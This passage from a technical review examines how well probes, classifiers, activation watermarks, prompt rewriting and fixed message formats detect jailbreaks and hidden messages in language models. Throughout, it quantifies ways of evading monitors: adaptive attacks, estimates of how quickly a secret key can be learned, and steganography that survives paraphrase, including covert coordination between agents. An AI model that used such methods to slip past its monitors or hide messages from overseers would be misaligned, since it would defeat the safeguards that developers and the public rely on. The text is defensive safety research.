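For the last row of the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded each direct request, and an automated grader checked that the new version still got a harmful answer. The rewording lowered the selected probe's recall from 91.4% to 57.5%. Kramár and colleagues call these prompts "adaptive red teaming", but the rewriting model never saw the probe's scores. They had first tried a more elaborate method that told the rewriting model whether each attempt had succeeded, but it did not do significantly better. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

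A developer with few labels for a new model may be able to reuse what a probe learned on an older one. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried this on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which, unlike most language models, doesn't use attention. They trained one detector on a small number of labelled prompts. For a second, they used the same number of prompts to map Llama-3.1-8B's activations to Falcon-Mamba's, then transferred a direction they had found in Llama with many more labels.

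Bosco and Srinivasan tested both detectors on a category of harm absent from Falcon-Mamba's labelled prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector trained from scratch caught 62.8% of harmful prompts and the transferred one caught 74.2%. The transferred detector had no advantage on kinds of harm that the labelled prompts did include. The few labels were enough for the detector trained from scratch to learn those kinds, but not the more general signal that was also present in the activations.

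### People paid to find jailbreaks

The most realistic evidence comes from tests in which people try to break a complete system. Cunningham and colleagues ran such tests on four generations of detectors for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first three used only external classifiers. The fourth, which they call production-grade, combines an internal probe with an external classifier and protects Claude Sonnet 4.5.

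The probe concatenates the activations from every layer and computes a linear score for each token. During training, it averages the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag.

The training also has to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange, although the harm may begin only halfway through. Two exchanges can start with the same harmless text and only one of them become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared text. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the averaged score *z* at token *t* a weight of

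*w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ) / Σ e^(*z*ₛ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens *s* that the probe scores. Tokens with low scores barely count, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, and the penalty for it is severe.

Cunningham and colleagues tested an early version of this probe on about 7,000 exchanges from previous attempts to break their systems. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, close to the rate for an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Using fewer layers gave worse results. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

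This doesn't establish a recall of 98.6%, because some of the attacks might have failed even without a detector. If recall were 98.6%, the relative entropy D(Q||P) between the attackers' exchanges and ordinary ones would be at least 9.7 bits.

The probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining a probe with a classifier catches attacks that either would miss alone. In the production-grade system, the probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the external classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The whole system uses 3.5% as much computing power as the oldest system.

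The testers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Detectors | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Share of production traffic flagged |
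|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | External | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | External | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | External | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | Internal and external | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system. They found its one serious vulnerability after 30 hours, and no method got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Given its flag rate, the system's false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%, even if every flag was wrong.

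One vulnerability is too few to show that this system is the strongest. If it were as weak as the oldest system, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different questions, rewards and models.

The rates also depend heavily on who is attacking. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, which runs the two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

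Recall can't be calculated from these rates, since the published counts don't show whether an attempt failed because a detector flagged it, the model refused or the method was poor. The rates still help a developer estimate how much work an attack takes, which recall on a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Human testers learn from each blocked attempt, but they can't see the detector's scores. Attackers who have a copy of the detector can do much better. Bailey and colleagues reported in 2024 that such attacks often cut the recall of internal detectors from 100% to 0%.

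Bosco and Srinivasan let an attacker tune its prompts against their complete defence on Falcon-Mamba-7B. The internal probe still flagged all 100 attacked prompts, which supports a true recall above 97% with 95% confidence. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 15% to 1%, but an attack that succeeds only 15% of the time against an unprotected model is weak to begin with. The same attack did weaken a detector on a transformer, the more common type of model.

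The false-alarm rate of the Falcon-Mamba probe depends on the benign prompts used to test it. The probe never flagged questions from two standard tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, but it flagged 21% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It also flagged 78% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers until Bosco and Srinivasan added such requests to its training data, after which it flagged none.

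A defense's performance against fixed attacks can be a poor guide to its performance against adaptive ones. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to ignore instructions planted in its data. One trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the planted instruction, and the other trains it to produce the activations it would have produced without that instruction. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first method and 29.6% against the second. The ranking reversed when an attacker was trained against each defended model, with success rates of 57.4% against the first method and 37.0% against the second. Both methods change the model instead of adding a detector, so the experiment has no recall or false-alarm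 rate.

A defender can adapt as well. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an external detector that protects AI agents as they use websites. After the researchers retrained it on their own attacks, the share of attacks that took control of one agent fell from 91.5% to 0%, but the false-alarm rate on harmless pop-up notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. On a second agent, successful attacks fell from 87.0% to 0% and false alarms rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The detector had probably learned to flag pop-ups in general.

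Some attackers adapt to the model but not to the detector. The corpus that Gupta and Tembey used included attacks strengthened until the model followed them. Such an attack changes what the model does but may leave a clear trace in its activations. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 cases in which an internal probe on Qwen3-8B had correctly flagged a planted instruction. In 47% of them, the model mentioned the risk in its text but took no defensive action. An internal detector can therefore catch attacks that the model fails to resist.

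### What a failed detector leaves open

A detector's measured recall and false-alarm rate together set a lower limit on how much the attackers' prompts differ from the benign ones. By the bounds given earlier, 90% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate requires a relative entropy D(Q||P) of at least 5.5 bits and a TV of at least 0.89. The table applies the same conversion to the results above. These conversions don't appear in the published papers, and the figures ignore sampling error.

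| Detector | Harmful prompts | False-alarm rate | Recall | TV at least | D(Q‖P) at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected Gemini probe (internal) | Direct requests | 0.7% | 91.4% | 0.91 | 6.1 bits |
| Selected Gemini probe (internal) | Reworded requests | 0.7% | 57.5% | 0.57 | 3.1 bits |
| More sensitive Gemini probe (internal) | Reworded requests | 1.9% | 96.1% | 0.94 | 5.3 bits |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (external) | Reworded requests | 0.3% | 79.4% | 0.79 | 5.9 bits |
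| Falcon-Mamba probe (internal) | Adaptive attack | 21% | 100% | 0.79 | 2.3 bits |

A detector's failure is weak evidence that the signal it looks for is gone. A more sensitive probe on the same model caught 96.1% of the reworded requests, so the signal had survived the rewording, even though the selected probe's results alone could suggest that the requests had moved most of the way towards ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues had good reason not to choose the more sensitive probe, since it also flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts.

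In general, a detector raises the lower limit on the distance only when it succeeds. A recall of 0% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, for example, means only that the relative entropy is at least 0.015 bits.

Gupta and Tembey reported an AUROC of 0.637 for PIShield on successful attacks against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. If higher PIShield scores always mean stronger evidence, its recall can't exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 27 percentage points at any threshold. Attention Tracker's AUROC on the same prompts was 0.949, so TV was at least 0.68.

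These distances also depend on which benign prompts a study uses. The 6.1 bits for direct requests come from a comparison with ordinary coding, so part of that distance is a difference in topic. Against harmless security questions, on which the selected probe had a 6.7% false-alarm rate, the limit falls to 3.2 bits for direct requests and 1.3 bits for reworded ones.

High recall is also weak evidence when false alarms are common. Even if the retrained detector for web agents caught every attack, its results would require a relative entropy of only 1.4 bits on the first agent and 0.4 bits on the second.

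An attacker who evades one detector may not have come any closer to P. For instance, adding strange text to a prompt may lower a particular probe's score while making the prompt less like anything an ordinary user would write. The altered prompt could then be easier for a different detector to catch than the original prompt. So a recall of 0% under adaptive attack shows that the developer can't rely on that detector, but not that the attack is undetectable.

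Successful detection proves only that the tested prompts differ from benign ones, and the attacker can choose a different Q next time. None of these experiments varies the amount of harmful content while holding the rest of the prompt constant, so they can't show how close to P an attacker could get with a smaller payload. The Falcon-Mamba probe scored perfectly against one attack on one model, but an attacker who asks for less or words the request differently may get past it.

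## Whether hiding a request worsens the answer

An attacker who gets past a detector still needs a useful answer. If disguising a request makes the model answer it badly, the harm is limited even when detection fails. Tests on older models suggested that disguising a request could make answers much worse, but this effect has shrunk as models have improved, and the best attacks largely avoid it.

### Payload and distortion

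Steganographers trade the size of a hidden message against distortion, the amount by which hiding it alters the cover. *Optimal Binary Coding for q⁺-state Data Embedding* (2016) describes two versions of the problem, in which the sender either minimizes distortion for a fixed message or maximizes the message's size within a fixed limit on distortion. Suppose Alice wants to hide 7,000 bits in an image. If she gives each bit its own position, about half the positions already hold the right value, and she changes the other 3,500. With the code described earlier, which carries 7 bits in a block of 127 positions, she makes about 992 changes but needs an image with 127,000 positions.

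Distortion only roughly predicts how easily a hidden message can be detected. *Exploring non-additive distortion in steganography* reports a method that lowered the distortion of hidden messages in images but made them easier to detect. Wang and Moulin proved that requiring perfect undetectability does not reduce the payload a sender can hide if the cover is uniformly random and the measure of distortion is suitably symmetric. One example is a cover made of coin tosses, where distortion is the number of tosses altered.

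Disguising a jailbreak request may worsen the model's answer, whereas in steganography Bob can read Alice's message perfectly however much she has altered the picture. The model has to work through the disguise and then answer the question, and the first task may interfere with the second. There is no theorem that it must, and an attacker who asks in an ordinary user's words loses no answer quality, so the effect of other disguises has to be measured.

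### Harmless questions behind artificial refusals

Dangerous answers are hard to grade. Experts are expensive, and the automated judges that researchers use instead differ in how they define success, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out. Researchers also need to know how well the same model would have answered without its safeguards.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They took biology and maths questions with known answers and instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safeguards. To check that odd wording wasn't itself the problem, they made a second version about things like unicorns and potions, and kept only the problems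 that the model still solved in that form. They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

"Before" refers to the model without the artificial refusals. "After" covers only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so a jailbreak's failures don't raise its tax.

In one test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was instructed to refuse grade-school maths problems, and jailbreaks were used to get it to answer. The worst jailbreak cut its accuracy from 94% to about 8%, a loss of 92%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success rate didn't predict how much accuracy fell. Simply cancelling the instruction to refuse restored full accuracy, so the instruction hadn't damaged the model's ability to solve the problems. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%. Wrong answers could look convincing.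 In one case, a model set out detailed working but arrived at 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

Cunningham and colleagues found large losses on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. It scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Relative to that baseline, the attacks removed about 85% and 51% of the model's performance. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the difference between the two attacks suggested to them that attackers could find others that reduce performance less.

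Evidence from real harmful questions is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Graders counted the relevant details in each answer. Jailbroken answers that passed averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. But the average pass mark was 4.4, and participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they weren't trying to reach 7.0. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unrestricted ones.

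### Stronger models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. They used harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mainly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the model to work through a question and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for the way that worked best. They chose the score without a jailbreak the same way.

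Across all 28 jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy across the 28.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
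| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss comes from the CloningScenarios benchmark, without which its average loss would be 3.5%. The drop there is large partly because extra thinking helped the model so much when it wasn't jailbroken. Maximum effort raised its score from 75.8% to 97.0% without a jailbreak, and from 62.7% to 73.2% with one.

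An attacker cares more about how good the answer is than about how much quality the jailbreak cost it. By that standard, jailbreaking did little to limit the strongest model's usefulness. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks.

Part of the explanation is that stronger models are better at reading disguised text. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks obscure the request, and Opus 4.5 could decipher several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models and found that success at deciphering the request correlated strongly with success at the task (*r* = 0.79).

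Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different attacks, which may explain the disagreement. In the earlier study, some of the attacks that worsened answers most had a second model rewrite the prompt. If the rewriting confused the question, a more capable target couldn't recover the lost information. None of Zhu and colleagues' attacks needed another model to write the prompt.

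### Longer disguises and harder reasoning

Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation ρ between tokens added and accuracy lost was 0.69, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. It was 0.85 on GPQA Diamond and only 0.41 on CloningScenarios, where the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.5 to measure how improbable each prompt was, token by token, and found no significant relationship with the accuracy loss. Improbable text can help a detector tell Q from P, but in these tests it didn't reliably make the answers worse.

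Jailbreaks also reduced accuracy more on tasks that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning a benchmark needs by comparing a model's score when it could reason first with its score when it had to answer immediately. The difference was 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 1 on WMDP. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. For the three strongest models, the rank correlation between reasoning demand and accuracy loss was 0.90, but Zhu and colleagues call the pattern only suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks. Nikolić and colleagues had found no increase in the accuracy loss as maths problems got harder.

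Lost reasoning accuracy matters because a real project may need many correct answers. On GPQA Diamond, the jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's score from 92.4% to 87.3%. If a project required ten such answers and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would fall from 45% to 26%. An attacker who can recognise a wrong answer can ask again, so the loss hinders people without expertise most. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks reflects this by scoring a jailbreak lower if an expert has to sort its useful outputs from its useless ones.

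A preliminary test on longer tasks found a much larger loss. Zhu and colleagues gave nine of the jailbreaks to an AI agent that searched the web, delegated work to other agents and wrote up the results. The agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. The average loss was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. Individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

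In early trials, the agent deciphered the request once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could easily have read. Zhu and colleagues therefore instructed it to keep its work disguised throughout, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the disguise. The 40% figure thus reflects the loss from incomplete concealment by attackers who had done little to adapt their methods to agents. The loss might be larger with full concealment and smaller with better-adapted attacks.

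### The strongest attack

The jailbreaks that evade detection best do not necessarily reduce accuracy the most. Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreaks on the three models that Anthropic protects with its deployed classifiers, using 25 harmful biology prompts. The strongest attack got 92% to 100% of the prompts past the classifier and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Its nearest rival got 84% past on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some elaborate disguises evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. Most of the others almost never evaded it, regardless of how much they reduced accuracy.

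Zhu and colleagues also compared 135 versions of the strongest attack. The correlation between a version's classifier score and how much it reduced accuracy was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. With 135 versions, a true correlation much beyond 0.25 in either direction is unlikely, but a weak one could have gone undetected. The scores were clustered, with 83 of the 135 between 0.9 and 1.0, and the versions in that group split a fixed number of questions, so the estimate for each was noisy.

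Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on harmful requests but accuracy on harmless ones, and assumed that the loss of accuracy would be similar for both. Even so, they recommend that developers stop relying on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's 2025 report had listed the loss among the evidence for its safeguards.

### A detector that shares the model's activations

The classifiers in these tests did not rely only on the model's activations. A separate classifier processes text differently from the model, so text that misleads the classifier may not impair the model's answer. A probe reads the same activations that the model uses to write its answer, so an attacker who changes them enough to fool the probe might also damage the answer. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) provides some evidence for this, since a model wrote less accurate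 SQL database queries when attackers disguised its activations.

Hiding a request doesn't necessarily make the answer much worse, even though the detector and the model use the same activations. In principle, an attacker could change the one weighted sum that a linear probe relies on while preserving most of the information needed for a good answer.

The closest published experiment comes from image generation. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, built a detector that reads the list of numbers into which a text encoder converts a prompt. It draws a boundary around ordinary prompts and flags anything outside. They tested it against an attacker with full access who looked for the prompt that maximises

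similarity to a harmful prompt − λ × distance outside the boundary

A larger λ puts more weight on evasion. Recall was 99% when λ was 0 and fell to 80% at 0.3, 35% at 0.5 and 12% at 1. If the test set held equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts, the published precision figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2% at each of these values.

Maljkovic and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up much of the harmful content. They support this with sample prompts and images, in which the harm seems to decrease as λ rises, but they didn't measure this decrease. The attack also ran for only ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker might preserve more of the meaning.

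Combining this design with the artificial refusals of Nikolić and colleagues would measure the trade-off for a language model. No published study appears to have done so. Researchers would choose a harmless subject with checkable answers, train an open-weight model to refuse questions about it, and train a probe on the model's activations to flag them. They would then let attackers with full access to both try to get answers, with different weights on evasion. The result would be a curve:

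U(*r*) = the highest accuracy of any attack that the probe catches at a rate of *r* or less

If U(*r*) stays close to the model's ordinary accuracy even when *r* is as low as the false-alarm rate, hiding a request barely worsens the answer. If U(*r*) falls steeply as *r* decreases, the detector limits harm even when it misses the attack. Any experiment would give only a lower bound on U(*r*), because a better attacker might achieve a higher value.

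An experiment should measure both evasion and accuracy on every attacked prompt. With 1,000 questions at each setting, it could measure an accuracy near 90% to within about two percentage points. Setting a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes many more prompts. Testing 100,000 benign ones would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value. Some tasks should have many steps, since the agent test suggests that concealment reduces performance most on those.

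Researchers could vary the payload in the same experiment by putting one, two, four or eight forbidden questions into prompts of equal length. They could then record how recall changes with the number of questions the model answers correctly. This would give the missing curve of detectability against payload, with payload measured in useful answers instead of hidden bits.

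## Secret detectors and rewritten prompts

The earlier limits on α and β assumed a detector that only reads prompts and an attacker who may know everything about it. A defender can change both conditions by giving the detector a secret key, rewriting prompts before the model sees them, or restricting how much prompts can vary. These measures can limit which distributions Q still deliver the payload unnoticed. But they don't increase the total variation distance between a given P and Q, so an attacker who copies ordinary prompts exactly is still safe from detection.

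### A key for the warden

A jailbreaker usually shares no key with the model, but a developer can give one to the detector. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by building a secret signal into the model's activations.

The developer uses the key to generate a random direction **w**, a list of random numbers as long as the list of activations at one layer. The developer then fine-tunes the model so that its activations **h** point towards **w** while it writes a harmful answer and away from **w** while it writes a harmless one. Cosine similarity measures the alignment at each token *t*, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction:

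*c*ₜ = (**h**ₜ · **w**) / (|**h**ₜ| |**w**|)

Training minimises the sum over tokens of

KLₜ − λ*r*ₜ*c*ₜ for harmful answers

KLₜ + λ*r*ₜ*c*ₜ for harmless answers

KLₜ is the relative entropy between the original and tuned models' next-token predictions, so this term keeps the tuned model's answers close to the original's. The constant λ sets the strength of the signal. The weight *r*ₜ rises from 0 to 1 over the course of the answer, because harmful answers usually become more explicit as they go on. The detector computes a weighted average of *c*ₜ over the answer's tokens, with more weight on later ones, and flags the answer if the average passes a threshold.

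An ordinary probe relies on a direction the model already uses to represent harm, so an attacker with similar training data can find nearly the same one. Such data doesn't help the attacker find a randomly chosen direction. With 4,096 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 in magnitude, so a substitute detector with a different key should be a poor guide to the real one.

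Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the original model, the method and how the developer draws keys. The attacker can also send the tuned model unlimited prompts and build any number of substitute detectors, but lacks the key and never learns whether the detector raised a flag. The tuned weights probably have to stay secret too. Training separates harmful from harmless activations along **w**, so anyone with those weights could estimate **w** by comparing the two kinds of activations.

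They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, against an automated search for jailbreaks. One version of the search ignored the detector, while the other tested its prompts against a substitute detector. The table gives recall on harmful answers.

| Monitor | What it reads | Search ignores the detector | Search practises on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Text | 10% | 15% |
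| Qwen3Guard-8B | Text | 12% | 21% |
| Ordinary probe | Activations | 25% | 7% |
| Activation watermark | Activations | 32% | 63% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the watermark catches three times as many attacks as the next-best monitor. But three of the four monitors did better against the search that had practised on a substitute, so the practice seems to have hurt the attacker. A useless substitute should be no worse than having none, which suggests the two searches produced different kinds of prompt. A sensible attacker would use whichever search works better. On that basis, the watermark's recall is 32%, compared with 7% to 12% for the others. The key still helps, but about two-thirds of the harmful answers get through.

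Comparing the two activation monitors is the most informative, because Aremu and colleagues trained both on the same data and layers. Practice cut the ordinary probe's recall from 25% to 7%, which is expected if the attacker could train a near copy of it.

A stronger attacker practised on four substitute detectors with different keys and kept only the harmful answers that all four missed. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 qualified, and 6 of those (37.5%) also escaped a fifth detector, about the same rate as after practice on one key. With only 16 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 61%, so the test can't rule out that some harmful answers produce a weak signal under every key.

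The tuning lowered the model's scores on seven standard tests by up to 2.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in programming. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also ten times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues set for their system. In a separate experiment, Aremu and colleagues taught a model facts about 20 invented people and gave each person a direction. Recall was about 80% at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but that rate amounts to about one false alarm in their 11,900 tests. Spotting memorised facts is also probably easier than spotting harm.

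### How long a secret lasts

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through publications, former employees and prolonged testing, and they are slow to replace, while a key should be quick to replace. An ordinary probe fails this standard even if its weights never leak, because its secrecy depends on nobody else training a similar one. Dworetzky and Fridrich's results on mismatched image detectors support this, since senders who practiced on a different network still got most of the benefit.

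Activation watermarking comes closer to the standard, but each new key requires fine-tuning the model again. This took about four hours on one graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model and would take far more computing time for a leading model.

How long a key remains useful depends on what the attacker sees. If the developer blocks flagged answers immediately, the attacker learns from each attempt whether the detector flagged the answer. In the tests of mismatched keys, an average of 37% of the attacks that beat one key also beat another. At that rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts without knowing the key has a 90% chance of getting at least one through.

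Learning the key takes longer. The following estimate is a new derivation. After *n* yes-or-no replies, an attacker can have reached at most 2^*n* different conclusions about **w**. Only a tiny share of random directions have a cosine similarity of ρ or more with any one guess, so a good chance of coming that close requires about

*n* ≥ (*d*/2) × log2(1/(1 − ρ²))

replies, where *d* is the number of activations. With *d* = 4,096 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 850. If the developer generated **w** from a 128-bit key, an attacker with unlimited computing power could need as few as 126 replies to identify it with 99% confidence, by the version of Fano's inequality used earlier. Either number is small for an automated attack that can open new accounts.

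A silent detector, which records flags for later review, reveals much less to the attacker. If ten harmful answers each had an independent 37% chance of escaping detection, all ten would escape about once in 21,000 attempts. But an attacker who reuses one wording that happens to escape detection may escape every time. The attacker also receives the harmful answers, so a silent detector works better against repeated misuse than against a single catastrophic request. If the developer later suspends the account, the attacker learns that something in the batch drew a flag, but not which prompt.

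Even a detector without a key can benefit from an attacker's ignorance. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had adapted to the model but not to their probe, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The probe had no secret direction, so this advantage would probably shrink once attackers could practise on the probe or a close copy.

### Rewriting the prompt

Alice hides a message by choosing among several acceptable ways of saying something. An active warden, who rewrites messages, can destroy the hidden message by making those choices again. Anwar and colleagues instruct a rewriting model to do this by keeping every fact, nuance and intention but choosing its own words, sentence boundaries, punctuation and order.

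A small change to the text can be enough to disrupt a hidden escape plan. *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026) shows that changing a single token can prevent the extraction of a message hidden in a language model's text, unless the hiding method tolerates such changes. Methods that tolerate them hide far less. *STEAD* (2026) reports that its own method hides 33 to 84 bits per 1,000 tokens, depending on the settings, compared with 14 for an earlier one. The text's entropy, which sets the theoretical maximum, was 3.5 to 7.8 bits per token, so STEAD's method reached about 1% of that maximum or less. At its highest rate, 240 tokens could still carry 20 bits, enough to specify one of a million requests to a receiver who knows the code.

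A jailbreaker's payload is different because it is part of the prompt's meaning, so a rewriter that preserves every intention also preserves the harmful request. It can still remove a disguise that depends on exact wording. If the rewriter can decode the disguise, it may state the request plainly, which makes the request easier for a probe to detect. If it can't, it may garble the request or copy the coded passage unchanged.

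A new extension of the earlier argument about rare prompts shows what a defender could gain from rewriting. If *f* is the rewriter, an attack succeeds only when the rewritten prompt *f*(*x*) belongs to S, the set of prompts that get harmful answers. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 1,000 belongs to S, but only one in 10,000 still gets a harmful answer after rewriting. The smallest possible relative entropy D(Q||P) for an attacker who always succeeds then rises from 10.0 to 13.3 bits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a detector that recognises the prompts that still get harmful answers could guarantee 100% recall, compared with 10% without rewriting. Rewriting could also backfire by turning a request the model would have refused into one it answers.

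Rewriting only the prompts that a detector flags loses most of the benefit. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid 104 messages in language models' answers through the choice of synonyms. Rewriting every answer prevented full recovery of 103 messages. Rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector with few false alarms stopped just one. A more sensitive detector gave better protection but led to changes in 35 of 104 innocent answers. An active warden therefore has to rewrite nearly everything, including code, quotations and poems whose exact wording users care about.

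A hidden message can survive rewriting when it is encoded in the meaning that the rewriter tries to preserve. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) hid one bit in each step of a model's written reasoning. A step stood for 1 if it mentioned how the approach might fail, and 0 otherwise. Each text carried about 4 to 6 bits. After ordinary rewriting, the share of messages that survived intact was up to 36 percentage points higher than when keywords carried the bits. Rewriting that targeted the pattern lowered the share of intact messages by 58 to 72 points compared with ordinary rewriting. Zhou and May didn't test whether a detector could notice the pattern.

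### Counting the remaining choices

A stricter warden accepts only messages in a standard form. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) presents such a system for AI agents that might be secretly coordinating. A small program called a verifier checks each message against fixed rules and rejects any that break them.

If a sender can choose freely among *k* acceptable versions of a message, the choice can carry log2 *k* bits. Suppose an agent reports a tool, a priority and a decision. It can list these three fields in six orders, so the choice of order can carry log2 6 ≈ 2.585 bits. If it can also call the tool by either of two names, there are 12 versions, and the choice can carry 3.585 bits per message, or about 72 bits over 20 messages. A rule that fixes both the order and the name leaves only one version, so the choice carries no bits.

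Choices of substance are harder to remove. If four plans would all serve the task, the agent can still send 2 bits per message by choosing among them, or 40 bits over 20 messages. Tailor's remedy is to let public random numbers decide between equally good plans. The verifier can then check that the agent followed the plan those numbers selected.

Tailor combines these counts in an upper bound:

total leakage ≤ sum of what the permitted choices reveal + sum of what the other channels reveal

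The proof is sound, but the developer has to supply a limit for each of the other channels, which include timing and the effects of an agent's actions. If the developer declares that timing leaks at most 0.1 bits per message and it actually leaks 1 bit, the certified total is wrong.

In Tailor's tests, a program tried to guess the agents' hidden state from their messages. With unrestricted messages, it beat the best constant guess by 31.5 percentage points on average. Paraphrasing reduced this advantage to 24.1 points, removing suspicious features reduced it to 18.1, and a fixed format reduced it to zero. The fixed format also had the highest usefulness score, though the tasks were structured and suited to forms. On more varied tasks, the advantage ranged from 2 points for summarising to 35 for planning and negotiation, where agents have more real choices. Against an adaptive attacker, the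 worst estimate of leakage was 2.585 bits (log2 6), enough to identify one of six hidden states, although the guessing program gained at most 5 points. Producing a cryptographic proof that each message followed the rules took about 27 seconds.

A developer could apply the same count to prompts. Suppose a chemical supplier's assistant accepts only a form on which the user chooses one of 1,000 products, 10 quantities and 50 regions. There are 500,000 possible forms, so a prompt can carry at most about 18.9 bits, and the supplier could check every combination in advance. But the count includes open requests as well as hidden ones, and a poisoner and a toxicologist can submit identical forms. A general chatbot also can't replace free text with a form.

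### When rewriting can't remove the payload

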